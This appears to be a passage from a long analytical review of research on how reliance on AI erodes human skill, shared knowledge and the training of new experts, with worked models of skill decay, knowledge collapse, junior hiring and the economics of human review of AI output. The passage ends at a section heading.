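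The students took each exam right after practice, so the gap in their scores reflects a failure to learn rather than forgetting. The experiment does not show how long the gap lasted. The 17% figure is an average over four sessions, each with an exam on that day's topic. Park and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a decline that built up over the sessions, and they base their forgetting rate of about 5% per session on it.

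*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar gap among working programmers. In the experiment, 52 people who regularly used Python had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library that was new to them. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs in full. On a 27-point quiz immediately afterward, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower, or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant.

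Quiz scores seemed to depend strongly on how participants used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86%. These groups are tiny, though. Participants also chose their own approach, so those more eager to learn may have asked better questions.

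The same difficulty affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was removed. But people who find puzzles hard may be more likely to ask for help.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces over a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce limits on AI use, so two people can submit equally good work after learning very different amounts. Yao matched these users to the entrants of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns were consistent with the idea that the qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI to supplement their practice and excluded those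 who used it to replace practice. If so, results achieved with AI are a poor proxy for skill, but an institution can still identify skilled people by testing them without AI.

### How quickly unused skills fade

The standard figures on forgetting come from research mostly unrelated to AI. A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which Krakauer uses to estimate a forgetting rate, pooled 189 data points from 53 studies. People's performance had dropped very little immediately after training, but by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then perform at about the 8th percentile of newly trained people. Skill at cognitive tasks scored on accuracy faded faster than skill at physical tasks scored on speed.

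The newer meta-analysis by Tatel and Ackerman (2025), *Procedural skill retention and decay*, covers 457 reports and finds a somewhat slower decline. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations per month, or about one standard deviation over a year. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after roughly 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after roughly 13 months. But the analysis includes only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube, so it provides little evidence about how soon a physician would lose the ability to judge a discharge plan.

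These rates also describe people who learned something and then stopped using it. A trainee who learned a procedure last spring and has since left it to the AI system resembles them more than a physician who has practiced for 28 years and still handles half of her cases alone. The physician should forget much more slowly.

### How quickly skills come back

In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that relearning a list he had forgotten took him less time than learning it the first time. Memory researchers call the time saved "savings." Whether the loop is reversible depends largely on how big these savings are for professional skills.

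Suppose the hospital's physicians have lost half of their unaided diagnostic ability when managers discover that the quality score has drifted from what patients need. If the physicians can recover in two weeks, the managers can switch the system off and admit fewer patients in the meantime, but if recovery takes two years, the managers will probably keep using a system they know is faulty. Skill that has to be relearned is less useful in an emergency, because nobody can relearn a procedure during a one-day outage.

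The models of the loop make opposite assumptions about how learning speed depends on current skill. In Krakauer's model, people who practice learn fastest when they have the least skill. In Park and colleagues' model, someone with no skill learns about 25 times more slowly than someone at half of full skill. Both models describe a person's ability with a single number, so a veteran who has forgotten everything is identical to a beginner. If veterans relearn faster than beginners learn, Park and colleagues' model overstates how hard it is to reverse veterans' dependence.

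No class in the Turkish experiment lost a skill and then regained it, although Park and colleagues also cite the tutor group as students who recovered fully. The tutor group had lost nothing to recover, and the students who used the plain chat were in different classes.

There is little direct evidence on how fast people relearn skills. Tatel and Ackerman warn that studies of forgetting need to separate retention from relearning, since people may regain some skill during the test itself. However, Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes research on soldiers who had gone without practice in tasks such as operating a missile launcher. Simple refresher exercises often failed to restore what they had known. Tatel also cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification,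 though this figure doesn't show how long relearning would take.

Organizations also lose dormant skills when the people who have them leave. A hospital can retrain physicians who learned their work before the AI system arrived, but once they retire, it has to teach their successors from the beginning.

### Practice, hints and tools that teach

Tatel and Ackerman suggest that occasional practice may slow forgetting. Okumura and colleagues' results fit this, since the center kept half of its units free of AI. But the Polish centers also mixed work with and without AI, so if AI did cause the drop there, regular unaided practice was not enough to prevent it.

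Park and colleagues simulated a rule requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI. The simulated people kept 92% more skill than in the baseline, where AI already failed 5% of the time. Periodic AI failures, which force people to practice, raised skill 2.7-fold. Both figures come from the simulation, and nobody has observed either effect in a workplace. The 92% gain is relative to the skill that remained without the rule. If that was 0.16, the simulation's average when AI has 90% of expert ability, the rule would raise it only to 0.31.

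The model does not imply that 20% is a safe amount in general. With the paper's standard rates, its learning equation shows that people who do 20% of all their work and delegate the rest end up with almost no skill. To keep a substantial amount, they need to do more than about 37.5% themselves. People keep more skill in the simulation because it assumes that AI can handle only about 70% of tasks, which leaves them extra practice on the others.

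For a practice rule to work, people also have to follow it when they would rather use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of participants told to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers solved this by switching to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists measures that institutions already use, such as requiring people to complete a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to AI, or to make their own judgment before they consult it. Shell, for example, has early-career employees frame a problem before they turn to AI. The paper offers a theoretical model and does not test how well these measures work. In the model, a company that values skill only as a backup invests most in its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and are the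 cheapest to bring up to a useful level.

Hints also leave people some of the work, and they can sometimes build skill as well as preserve it. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 participants algebra and statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT hints produced significantly larger learning gains than no help, but the gains from ChatGPT and human hints did not differ significantly. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, also tested students after a delay. AI tutoring produced gains when the program had students practice until they got three answers in a row right, but these gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material they had practiced.

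Good hints may require someone who already understands the problem. Teachers in the Turkish experiment wrote out the solution and common mistakes for every exercise, and the tutor used these to guide students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, describes a British trial in which expert tutors supervised the AI and could revise its messages. The hospital could do something similar with old cases whose outcomes it knows, but nobody has the answer for a new patient in advance.

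Using a tool can also teach people to manage without it. Krakauer cites evidence that people who navigate by map still know the area after the map is gone. Park and colleagues cite a three-year study of satellite navigation in which heavier use was associated with a steeper decline in spatial memory (a correlation of −0.68), though this does not show that the devices caused the decline. Krakauer adds that people cannot learn the whole method of a large enough AI model, no matter how open its workings are, because no one could hold it in mind. They may still learn from its explanation of a particular answer, as the two programmers who questioned the assistant about its code apparently did.

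### From a single task to a whole system

Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered seven concepts from one library. Someone responsible for a large software system also needs to know how its parts depend on each other, why earlier programmers built them that way and what usually breaks. People pick this up over months from many small tasks. An experiment that lasts about an hour can't show whether early gaps in understanding compound or whether programmers fill them when something breaks.

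It also cannot show whether people who learned less then delegate more of their next task, which researchers would need to know to estimate the loop gain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such data are scarce. Controlled experiments can test what people can do alone, but not at the scale of current AI use. Companies' usage records have that scale but do not show what users could do without the tool.

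The tools have also changed. The students in Turkey used a 2023 model that got half of their problems wrong, and the programmers had to write questions for a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, which do not require them to think through what to ask. Shen and Tamkin also attribute much of what the group without AI learned to the practice of fixing its own errors, and more reliable tools leave people fewer errors to notice and fix.

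## Shared knowledge and the supply of new experts

Suppose a physician at the hospital spends an evening working out why a patient with a new type of heart valve keeps running a fever. The answer helps her patient. If she writes the case up, it also helps physicians elsewhere who see the same valve, though none of them pays her for it. Economists call such an effect on others an externality. If an AI system gives her the diagnosis in a minute, her patient does just as well and she saves the evening, but nobody else learns anything about the valve.

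Choices like hers can each make sense and still, together, reduce what a society knows. AI may also give fewer young people the chance to become experts.

### How a society keeps its knowledge current

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how infections spread, is the same for everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case. Each kind makes the other more valuable. In the model, knowing the symptoms is worth nothing to someone who knows no medicine.

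A person who makes an effort to learn about her own case also adds a little to the general knowledge that later cohorts inherit. She ignores this contribution when deciding how hard to work, because it is a negligible share of the total. The AI provides information only about her own case, which is what she was working to learn, so she makes less effort. More general knowledge leads her to make more effort, because it makes what she learns about her case more useful.

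Let X be the precision of general knowledge, meaning one divided by the variance of the errors in what people believe. It changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + d

E is the precision that everyone's effort adds, and d is the error variance added as the world changes. Suppose X is 10 and d is 0.05. If E is 10, precision rises to 20 and the variance falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Change in the world then adds 0.05, which returns the variance to 0.1 and X to 10. If E were 5, X would fall to 8.6.

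A smaller stock needs far less upkeep, because a small change in the world hardly worsens beliefs that are already vague. An E of 0.053 is enough to maintain an X of 1, and an E of 0.0005 is enough for an X of 0.1. When X is small, a tenfold drop in X reduces the necessary upkeep about a hundredfold.

### Why the elasticity of effort decides the outcome

A stock that has shrunk will recover if people's effort falls less than the upkeep does. In the model, effort e imposes a burden of e^α/α, where α is above 1, and people work until the burden of a little more effort would equal its return. The elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its return falls by 1%, is then 1/(α − 1). If the return halves, effort falls to a quarter of its previous level when α is 1.5 (an elasticity of 2) and to one thirty-second when α is 1.2 (an elasticity of 5).

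When general knowledge, X, is scarce, the return to effort is roughly proportional to the square root of X. A tenfold drop in X therefore lowers the return by a factor of about 3.2, while upkeep falls a hundredfold. If the elasticity of effort with respect to the return is 2, effort falls only tenfold, so the stock of knowledge grows back. If the elasticity is 5, effort falls 316-fold and the stock dwindles to nothing. At 4, effort and upkeep fall equally fast.

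Below 4, any society that starts with some general knowledge ends up at the same positive level. Better AI lowers that level but doesn't cause general knowledge to collapse. Above 4, a state with no general knowledge is also stable, and a tipping point separates it from the high-knowledge state. As AI gets more accurate, the high-knowledge state falls and the tipping point rises until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge collapses no matter how much people knew at the start.

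The equations give the following long-run stocks for a society that starts at an X of 10, with d at 0.05. (The figures assume that a person's own effort adds little to the other information she has about her case.)

| Direct cut in the return to effort because of AI | Long-run X, exponent 1.5 (elasticity 2) | Long-run X, exponent 1.2 (elasticity 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 8.5 | 6.5 |
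| 40% | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 5, the tipping point is at about 0.0002 without AI, so society would have to forget nearly everything to reach it. The tipping point rises to 0.04 when AI cuts the return by 40%, and it meets the high state at about 0.6 when the cut is just under half. People might notice little until late, because general beliefs in the model are good enough to act on 99.8% of the time at an X of 10 and still 91% at 2.9, but only 56% at 0.6.

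An elasticity above 4 is a strong assumption. It means that a medical resident who studies sixteen hours a week would cut back to one hour or less if studying became half as useful. Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of training, make effort less elastic. The threshold of 4 depends on how closely learning about a case is tied to contributing to general knowledge. If people's public contribution varied with the square of their effort, the threshold would drop to 2, and if it varied with the square root, the threshold would rise to 8. Kallel adds that the elasticity probably differs between fields, so some fields could collapse while others do not.

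### The most useful level of accuracy

Up to a point, more accurate AI makes people in the model better off, even in the long run. Beyond that point it makes them worse off, because each further improvement in advice helps less while each further loss of general knowledge hurts more. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on what people know about their cases beforehand, that when collapse is possible, the best accuracy is below the level that causes it. As the community that shares knowledge grows very large, the ratio of the best accuracy to that level approaches 1/α, or 83% when the exponent α is 1.2. Wider sharing always helps, but the accuracy a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share.

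They therefore consider a regulator who adds noise to AI advice. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator first blocks the advice completely until people have rebuilt that knowledge, then permanently limits how accurate the advice can be. This works as long as general knowledge is above the tipping point that applies without AI. In the example above, that point is so low that society could recover from almost any loss, though slowly at first. But a regulator would need to know the elasticity to set the limit, and few patients would accept deliberately worsened medical advice. Kallel considers the remedy politically infeasible and would rather improve how people collect and share validated human knowledge.

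### When AI adds to general knowledge

In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That is no longer true in every field, since AI systems now prove major theorems. To cover such cases, Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that AI adds a fixed amount of precision each period by producing its own data, without human effort. The stock of general knowledge then cannot fall to zero. With the numbers used above, keeping X at 10 takes 10 units per period. If AI supplied one unit, X would never settle below 4, even with no human effort. If AI supplied 10 units, X would never settle below 10. Better advice on individual cases still reduces human effort in this version, and society may still end up with less general knowledge than before.

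This makes a total collapse of knowledge unlikely wherever AI can do research whose results can be checked. It is less reassuring about understanding, because X measures the accuracy of publicly available beliefs, and the model assumes that people can use them. If no mathematician can follow a proof, society can still rely on the result, but nobody can explain or redo the proof. The extension also fits mathematics better than medicine, where testing a new treatment rule can take years of trials.

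AI may also help people find and combine what others have learned. Even allowing for this, Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge shrinks toward zero as AI advice becomes ever more accurate, unless sharing also improves fast enough.

Another objection is that the model treats people as identical and puts them in separate cohorts that each choose their effort only once. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the results on stability would change if the model included overlapping generations, with older people passing on what they know.

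People can also go back to learning for themselves when an AI's answers fail. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses research on Rogers' paradox. Copying spreads because it takes less effort than finding things out. But as more people copy, fewer keep the information up to date, and the population ends up no better off than if nobody copied. Collins and colleagues found the same paradox in simulations of people who could also learn from an AI system. It disappeared when people relearned for themselves after a copied answer failed. At the hospital, this would require physicians who notice the failure and still know how to investigate it.

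### Programmers stop asking in public

The best evidence on shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, cited by Kallel, found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. According to PPC Land, programmers posted 1,442 new questions in July 2026, or 0.7% of the 207,204 posted in March 2014.

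AI can't explain all of that decline, because question volume peaked long before generative AI, as Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask*. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) attributes the earlier part to better search engines and documentation. The comparison with other sites and regions is therefore stronger evidence about AI's effect than the much larger fall since 2014.

The questions people stopped asking may have been only the easy ones. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study by Sharma and Li of 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT came out, novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. That supports the idea that people use the time AI saves them to work on harder problems, and Kallel writes that the collapse model would fail outright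 if this happened systematically. But by July 2026 Stack Overflow was getting fewer than 1,672 questions a month in total, so the increase can't have lasted there.

Kallel notes that programmers may still be solving hard problems in private chats and company wikis. Other programmers can't look up those solutions. An AI company that trains on the chats could pass the lessons on to its users. This would restore some of the sharing, but people would get the knowledge only through the AI.

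Acemoglu and colleagues cite signs of a similar pattern on Wikipedia: people read and wrote less in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. We can't infer the elasticity of effort from either site, because people can stop sharing their work without working less. A programmer might spend all day on a bug, for example, and not post the solution.

### Does AI get worse when people contribute less?

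AI systems learned much of what they know from text that people wrote, so a decline in human knowledge might eventually make AI worse too. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model this with three variables: human cognition (H), the quality of the available data (Q) and the capability of AI models (M). Without outside help such as education or data curation, and with some constants merged, their equations are:

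dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH

dQ/dt = cH − kuM

dM/dt = eQ − muM

The letter u stands for the share of thinking that people hand over to AI, and the other parameters are fixed rates. People think better with practice and worse as they offload more. Good thinking improves the data, good data improves the AI, and material produced with AI degrades both the data and the AI. Wu and colleagues describe three regimes: one in which all three variables grow, a fragile balance, and a decline into a state with little diversity. They write that the system switches to decline when u passes a critical threshold.

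The equations don't produce such a switch. For any fixed u above zero, they have exactly one long-run state, which is stable. Human cognition settles at a(1 − u)/(bu). If a and b are equal, that is 4 when people offload a fifth of their thinking, 1 when they offload half and 0.25 when they offload four fifths. The threshold in the simulations is the point where data quality falls most steeply as u rises, but the curve is smooth throughout. The feedback loop is also incomplete, because neither Q nor M appears in the first equation. As with Huang and Vishnoi's learners, there is no tipping point when reliance stays fixed. Unlike effort in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, u doesn't respond to the other variables.

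So far, AI has become much better at programming even as activity on Stack Overflow has fallen sharply, partly because AI developers can train it on problems whose solutions a computer can test. A shortage of new human work may matter more in fields without such tests. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, though, less accurate AI would give people a reason to put in more effort again, so a decline in AI quality that people noticed could help stabilize general knowledge.

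### Why firms may train too few people

Some expertise is never written down. A medical resident learns which patients to worry about by working next to an expert, and that takes up the expert's time. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker explained why employers are reluctant to pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere. As Singh and colleagues recount his argument, a trained worker can leave for any employer who pays what she is now worth, so the firm that trained her recovers nothing. Workers therefore pay for the training themselves by accepting low wages while they learn.

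Singh and colleagues calculate the share of work a firm has to leave to people to keep their skill from declining. The share is γ/(φπ + γ), where γ is the rate at which people forget, φ the rate at which they learn and π the probability that the AI fails. With the rates from their numerical example (0.3 for forgetting and 0.5 for learning), the share is 75% when the AI fails 20% of the time, 92% when it fails 5% of the time and 98% when it fails 1% of the time. People in the model learn partly by taking over when the AI fails, so a more reliable AI gives them less practice.

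A firm that can't lose its workers to rivals does the opposite, involving people less as it expects fewer failures, because a skilled backup becomes less valuable. The gap between what skill requires and what the firm chooses depends partly on the assumption about practice. If people learned just by working alongside an AI that functions well, 37.5% would be enough however rarely the AI failed.

Competition for workers can lead firms to involve people in the work more or less. If people choose jobs for what they will learn, a firm that can't offer higher pay has a reason to keep them involved, even though they may leave. In the model, this mostly benefits workers whose skill is already close to the AI's, so it does little for beginners. If people care only slightly about learning, firms involve them even less than a firm with no rivals would. Two identical firms can also end up in different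 roles, with one training people and the other hiring from the shared pool.

Even a firm that foresees the loss of skill may accept it, because the gains from AI come before the loss. Catrinescu describes a model by Caosun and Aral in which someone decides how heavily a worker uses AI. Caosun and Aral call the resulting loss of skill an augmentation trap when whoever decides doesn't bear all the consequences. For example, a manager who plans three years ahead may decide for a worker with thirty years of her career left, or a firm may ignore what the worker's skill would earn her elsewhere.

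### Fewer places next to the best experts

Training could get worse even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models workers who spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up with that expert's skill. The best experts train several novices each, so good practices spread and the economy grows.

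Suppose a hospital's best diagnostician has ten residents who prepare cases for her. An AI system takes over part of this work, and she now needs only six. The other four go to work for weaker physicians, who can now afford residents. All ten still have jobs and the region treats more patients, but only six residents learn from her. Ten years later, there are fewer excellent physicians to teach the next group. In Ide's model, better automation can thus raise output immediately but slow growth afterward, even if the number of entry-level jobs doesn't change.

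The four residents might have paid to stay, since the training is worth a lot over a career. But they have no savings, and they can't borrow against their future skill because a bank can't repossess it. They can offer only their labor, which AI has just made less valuable. The diagnostician therefore has no reason to take into account what they would have gained.

The result reverses if AI saves the diagnostician enough supervision time. If she can run two teams of six, she trains twelve residents instead of ten, and good practice spreads faster. New tasks that need junior workers have the same effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but has only anecdotal reports of graduates moving to smaller firms. Nobody has yet tracked whom young workers learn from before and after their employers adopt AI.

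### What has happened to junior hiring

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. With data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

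Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in their sample than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026), however, reports that the researchers Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu found that 7.3% of US graduates aged 22 to 25 were unemployed in summer 2026, up from 6.3% in 2022 but down from 7.8% in 2024. They found no significant difference in employment trends between recent and older graduates, or between jobs with more and less exposure to AI.

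Both studies could be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a restaurant isn't unemployed. The payroll data are more informative about the supply of future programmers, since she isn't learning to program in that job.

Other indicators collected by Catrinescu are also mixed. In May 2026, entry-level US job postings on the site Indeed were 7.5% lower than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7% higher. But US employers surveyed in spring planned to hire 5.6% more people from the class of 2026. The European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to the business cycle, and the OECD concludes that language models seem to play only a limited role in young people's difficulties.

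### Whether the supply of experts can recover

If junior hiring recovers, that alone won't show that firms are producing experts. Catrinescu extends the model of Caosun and Aral to a firm with junior and senior workers. In this model, junior employment falls first, because AI takes over routine work, and in most versions it reaches its lowest point in 2027. Later, AI covers more of the work that used to need seniors, and the firm assigns that work to cheaper juniors. Their share of the staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. But juniors can become seniors only by practicing on work that AI doesn't cover, and there is less and less of it.

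The firm in this simulation loses no output until 2032, when it has too few seniors for the work that still needs them. The loss is 1.5% of its tasks by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates are speculative because they depend on how fast AI absorbs experts' judgment, which nobody has measured. But a long delay is plausible, because seniors who trained before AI arrived will keep working for decades. Rohde argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) that managers meanwhile take visible AI output as proof that they no longer need the people who used to do the work, but presents no new data.

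A shortage of experts can be reversed as long as some are left. If a region has only 20 specialists and each can train two people over five years, it will have 60 after five years and 180 after ten, ignoring retirements. This requires ten years of funding and enough work for the trainees to practice on. If Ide is right about how skill passes from one person to another, the new specialists will be only as good as the original 20.

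## What it costs to check AI work

A hospital with few experts left has to decide which of the AI system's decisions are worth their time. Suppose a mistaken discharge order causes $10,000 of harm on average, a physician's review costs $40, and the physician catches 80% of mistakes. If 1% of orders contain a mistake, each review prevents 0.01 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $80 of harm, so it is worth doing. In general, checking pays when

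error rate × loss × chance of detection > cost of checking

With these figures, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 0.5%. If physicians get out of practice and catch only 40% of mistakes, that threshold rises to 1%. Checking a system that errs in 0.7% of orders would then no longer be worthwhile, even though its error rate had not changed.

The $40 is the verification cost, meaning the time, money and expertise needed to check whether a result is what was wanted. Finding a mistake also has to lead to a correction. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

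### When skipping checks is harmless

If the system makes a mistake in 0.3% of orders, a thousand orders contain three mistakes, which cost $30,000. Reviewing all thousand would cost $40,000 and prevent $24,000 of that loss. The hospital is right to skip the reviews, provided it knows the error rate and the loss per mistake.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small AI model drafted 140 briefs with figures from company filings. An automatic auditor that knew the correct figures found no errors, which implies with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 2.1%. At the costs Lijo had set, checking was worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5%, so checking these drafts was probably not worthwhile.

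Once the hospital stops reviewing orders, it no longer measures the error rate. The vendor may update the system, or different patients may arrive, and the rate may rise to 2%. Reviewing a thousand orders would then prevent $160,000 of harm for $40,000, but nobody would know. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below some threshold, the number of audits needed is about three divided by that threshold, and none of them can find a mistake. For a threshold of 0.5%, that is 600 audits, or about 750 if the auditors catch only 80% of mistakes. At $40 each, 750 audits cost about $30,000, and the hospital has to repeat them whenever the system changes.

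Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that reviews can also mislead, because institutions see only the errors that reviewers catch. If the AI makes mistakes in 1% of orders and physicians catch 80% of them, they find eight mistakes per thousand orders. They would find four if either their detection rate or the AI's error rate halved, and a manager who looks only at the number found can't tell which happened. The manager would have reason to stop reviewing if the AI had improved, but to retrain the reviewers if their detection had worsened, since they prevented $80 of harm per review at their old detection rate.

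### How long a careful reviewer checks

Reviewers also decide how long to look. In Lijo's model, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error that is there, repairing it takes ten minutes, and an error that gets through costs 600 minutes later. Checking then pays only if the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time in minutes is

5 × ln(error rate / 0.85%)

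This gives 12.3 minutes at an error rate of 10% and 4.3 minutes at 2%. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished work still contains an error. The reviewer stops when the chance of a remaining error is too small to justify another minute, and that point is the same however many errors there were at the start. Better AI therefore makes the work faster without making it more accurate, until the AI is so good that nobody needs to check it. (The result is exact only if the chance of finding a remaining error stays constant from minute to minute.)

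Suppose a reviewer loses practice and now needs ten minutes to find an error. The rate of undetected errors doubles to 1.7%. If the AI errs 10% of the time, her best response is to check for longer, 17.7 minutes, which at least gives her more practice. But if the AI errs 2% of the time, her best response is to check less, for only 1.7 minutes. In this model, lost skill leads to less checking when the AI is already fairly reliable, with an error rate up to about 2.7 times the rate at which checking becomes worthwhile.

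People who trust the AI too much also appear to save time. A reviewer who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task (if the true error rate is above 8.5%), but the extra errors make the total loss 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only 7 minutes. Lijo also reanalyzes a study in which consultants got a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who had GPT-4 and some instruction in using it took 26 minutes and got 60% of answers right, while those without AI took 38 minutes and got 84.5% right. Using the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to fix. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have checked less because little was at stake.

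In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a completed one. If experts review every output, even a perfect AI system can therefore speed up the work by at most a factor of 3.7.

### Doing the work, delegating it and checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes checking, which the model by Huang and Vishnoi left out. Workers choose how much to delegate and how carefully to check the AI's output. When they find an error, they redo the task themselves, which takes effort and may also fail.

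In the paper's main example, people succeed at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A physician needs one unit of effort to do a task herself. If her checking ability is below about 0.35 on the model's scale, she does everything herself. If it is just above that, she delegates everything, checks with moderate care and catches about 35% of the AI's errors. Her success rate drops from 75% to 74%, but she saves some effort. The hospital is worse off because it cares more about success than about saving her effort.

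The switch is abrupt because she gains the same amount from each task she delegates, so if delegating one is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. Huang and colleagues show that the switch becomes gradual if delegating each additional task has a larger downside than the last. This is probably true of real jobs, because tasks differ, so the abruptness is partly a result of treating tasks as identical.

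Better AI can make a poor checker's results worse. If the physician's checking ability is only 0.1 and the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she does the work herself and succeeds 75% of the time. When the AI's success rate rises to 70%, it becomes worthwhile for her to delegate everything without checking, and her success rate falls to 70%. It returns to 75% only when the AI's success rate reaches 75%.

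Skill is fixed in this model, but the model suggests what would happen if skill faded. If a physician gets worse at checking but still finds the work itself easy, she goes back to doing it herself and regains practice. If the work has also become hard for her (above 1.4 units of effort in the example), she delegates it without checking. The loop is therefore more dangerous when people lose the ability to do the work as well as to check it.

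Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using one clinician who read 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician agreed with experts on every condition in 17 cases, and the AI did so in 14. With the AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time than alone. By their calculation, the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors. The scores differ by one to three cases, and Huang and colleagues don't treat these differences as a test of the model.

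### Paying people to look for rare errors

Hospitals can't see how hard a reviewer concentrates, so they may want to pay for results instead. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that paying for results gets more expensive as AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes their result.

Suppose a hospital pays a reviewer a bonus for every correct result. Her effort changes the result only when the AI has made an error. Under simple assumptions about the cost of effort, the share of AI errors she chooses to catch equals the bonus times the AI's error rate. To get her to catch half of them, the hospital must offer a bonus of 5 when the AI errs 10% of the time, 50 when it errs 1% of the time and 500 when it errs 0.1% of the time. The hospital pays this bonus on nearly every task, because almost all results are correct even without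 her effort. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy completely avoids this rise in cost. For complicated rules, they prove only that the cost rises much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate.

The result also depends on pay never being negative. In the same example, a fine of 50 for each wrong result would produce the same effort at an error rate of 1%, and the reviewer would pay only 0.25 per task on average. Malpractice law works somewhat like this. But large, rare penalties are hard on people who can't afford them, and they don't work if no one discovers the error.

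According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may respond by limiting its use of AI, by relying on AI alone and accepting some failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. In a related paper, *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) find that AI makes satisfactory work much easier to produce, so firms must pay more to keep effort high. Some firms switch to low-paid jobs that demand little, even where good jobs would create more value overall.

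Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the hospital alters 5% of the AI's proposals and pays a reviewer a bonus of 10 for each alteration she corrects, she again chooses to catch half of all errors. The bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per task, no matter how good the AI is. Planted errors also show what share of mistakes reviewers catch, which ordinary reviews don't. They have to resemble real errors, or reviewers will learn to spot them, and someone must remove any that reviewers miss before they affect a patient. The hospital could use old AI mistakes that physicians have already corrected.

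Another possibility is to give people only the cases where the AI is unsure. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy in the study was to let the AI decide the confident cases alone and leave the uncertain ones to people, who could also see its prediction. This gives people fewer cases to check carefully, but it works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors.

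### What overloaded reviewers do

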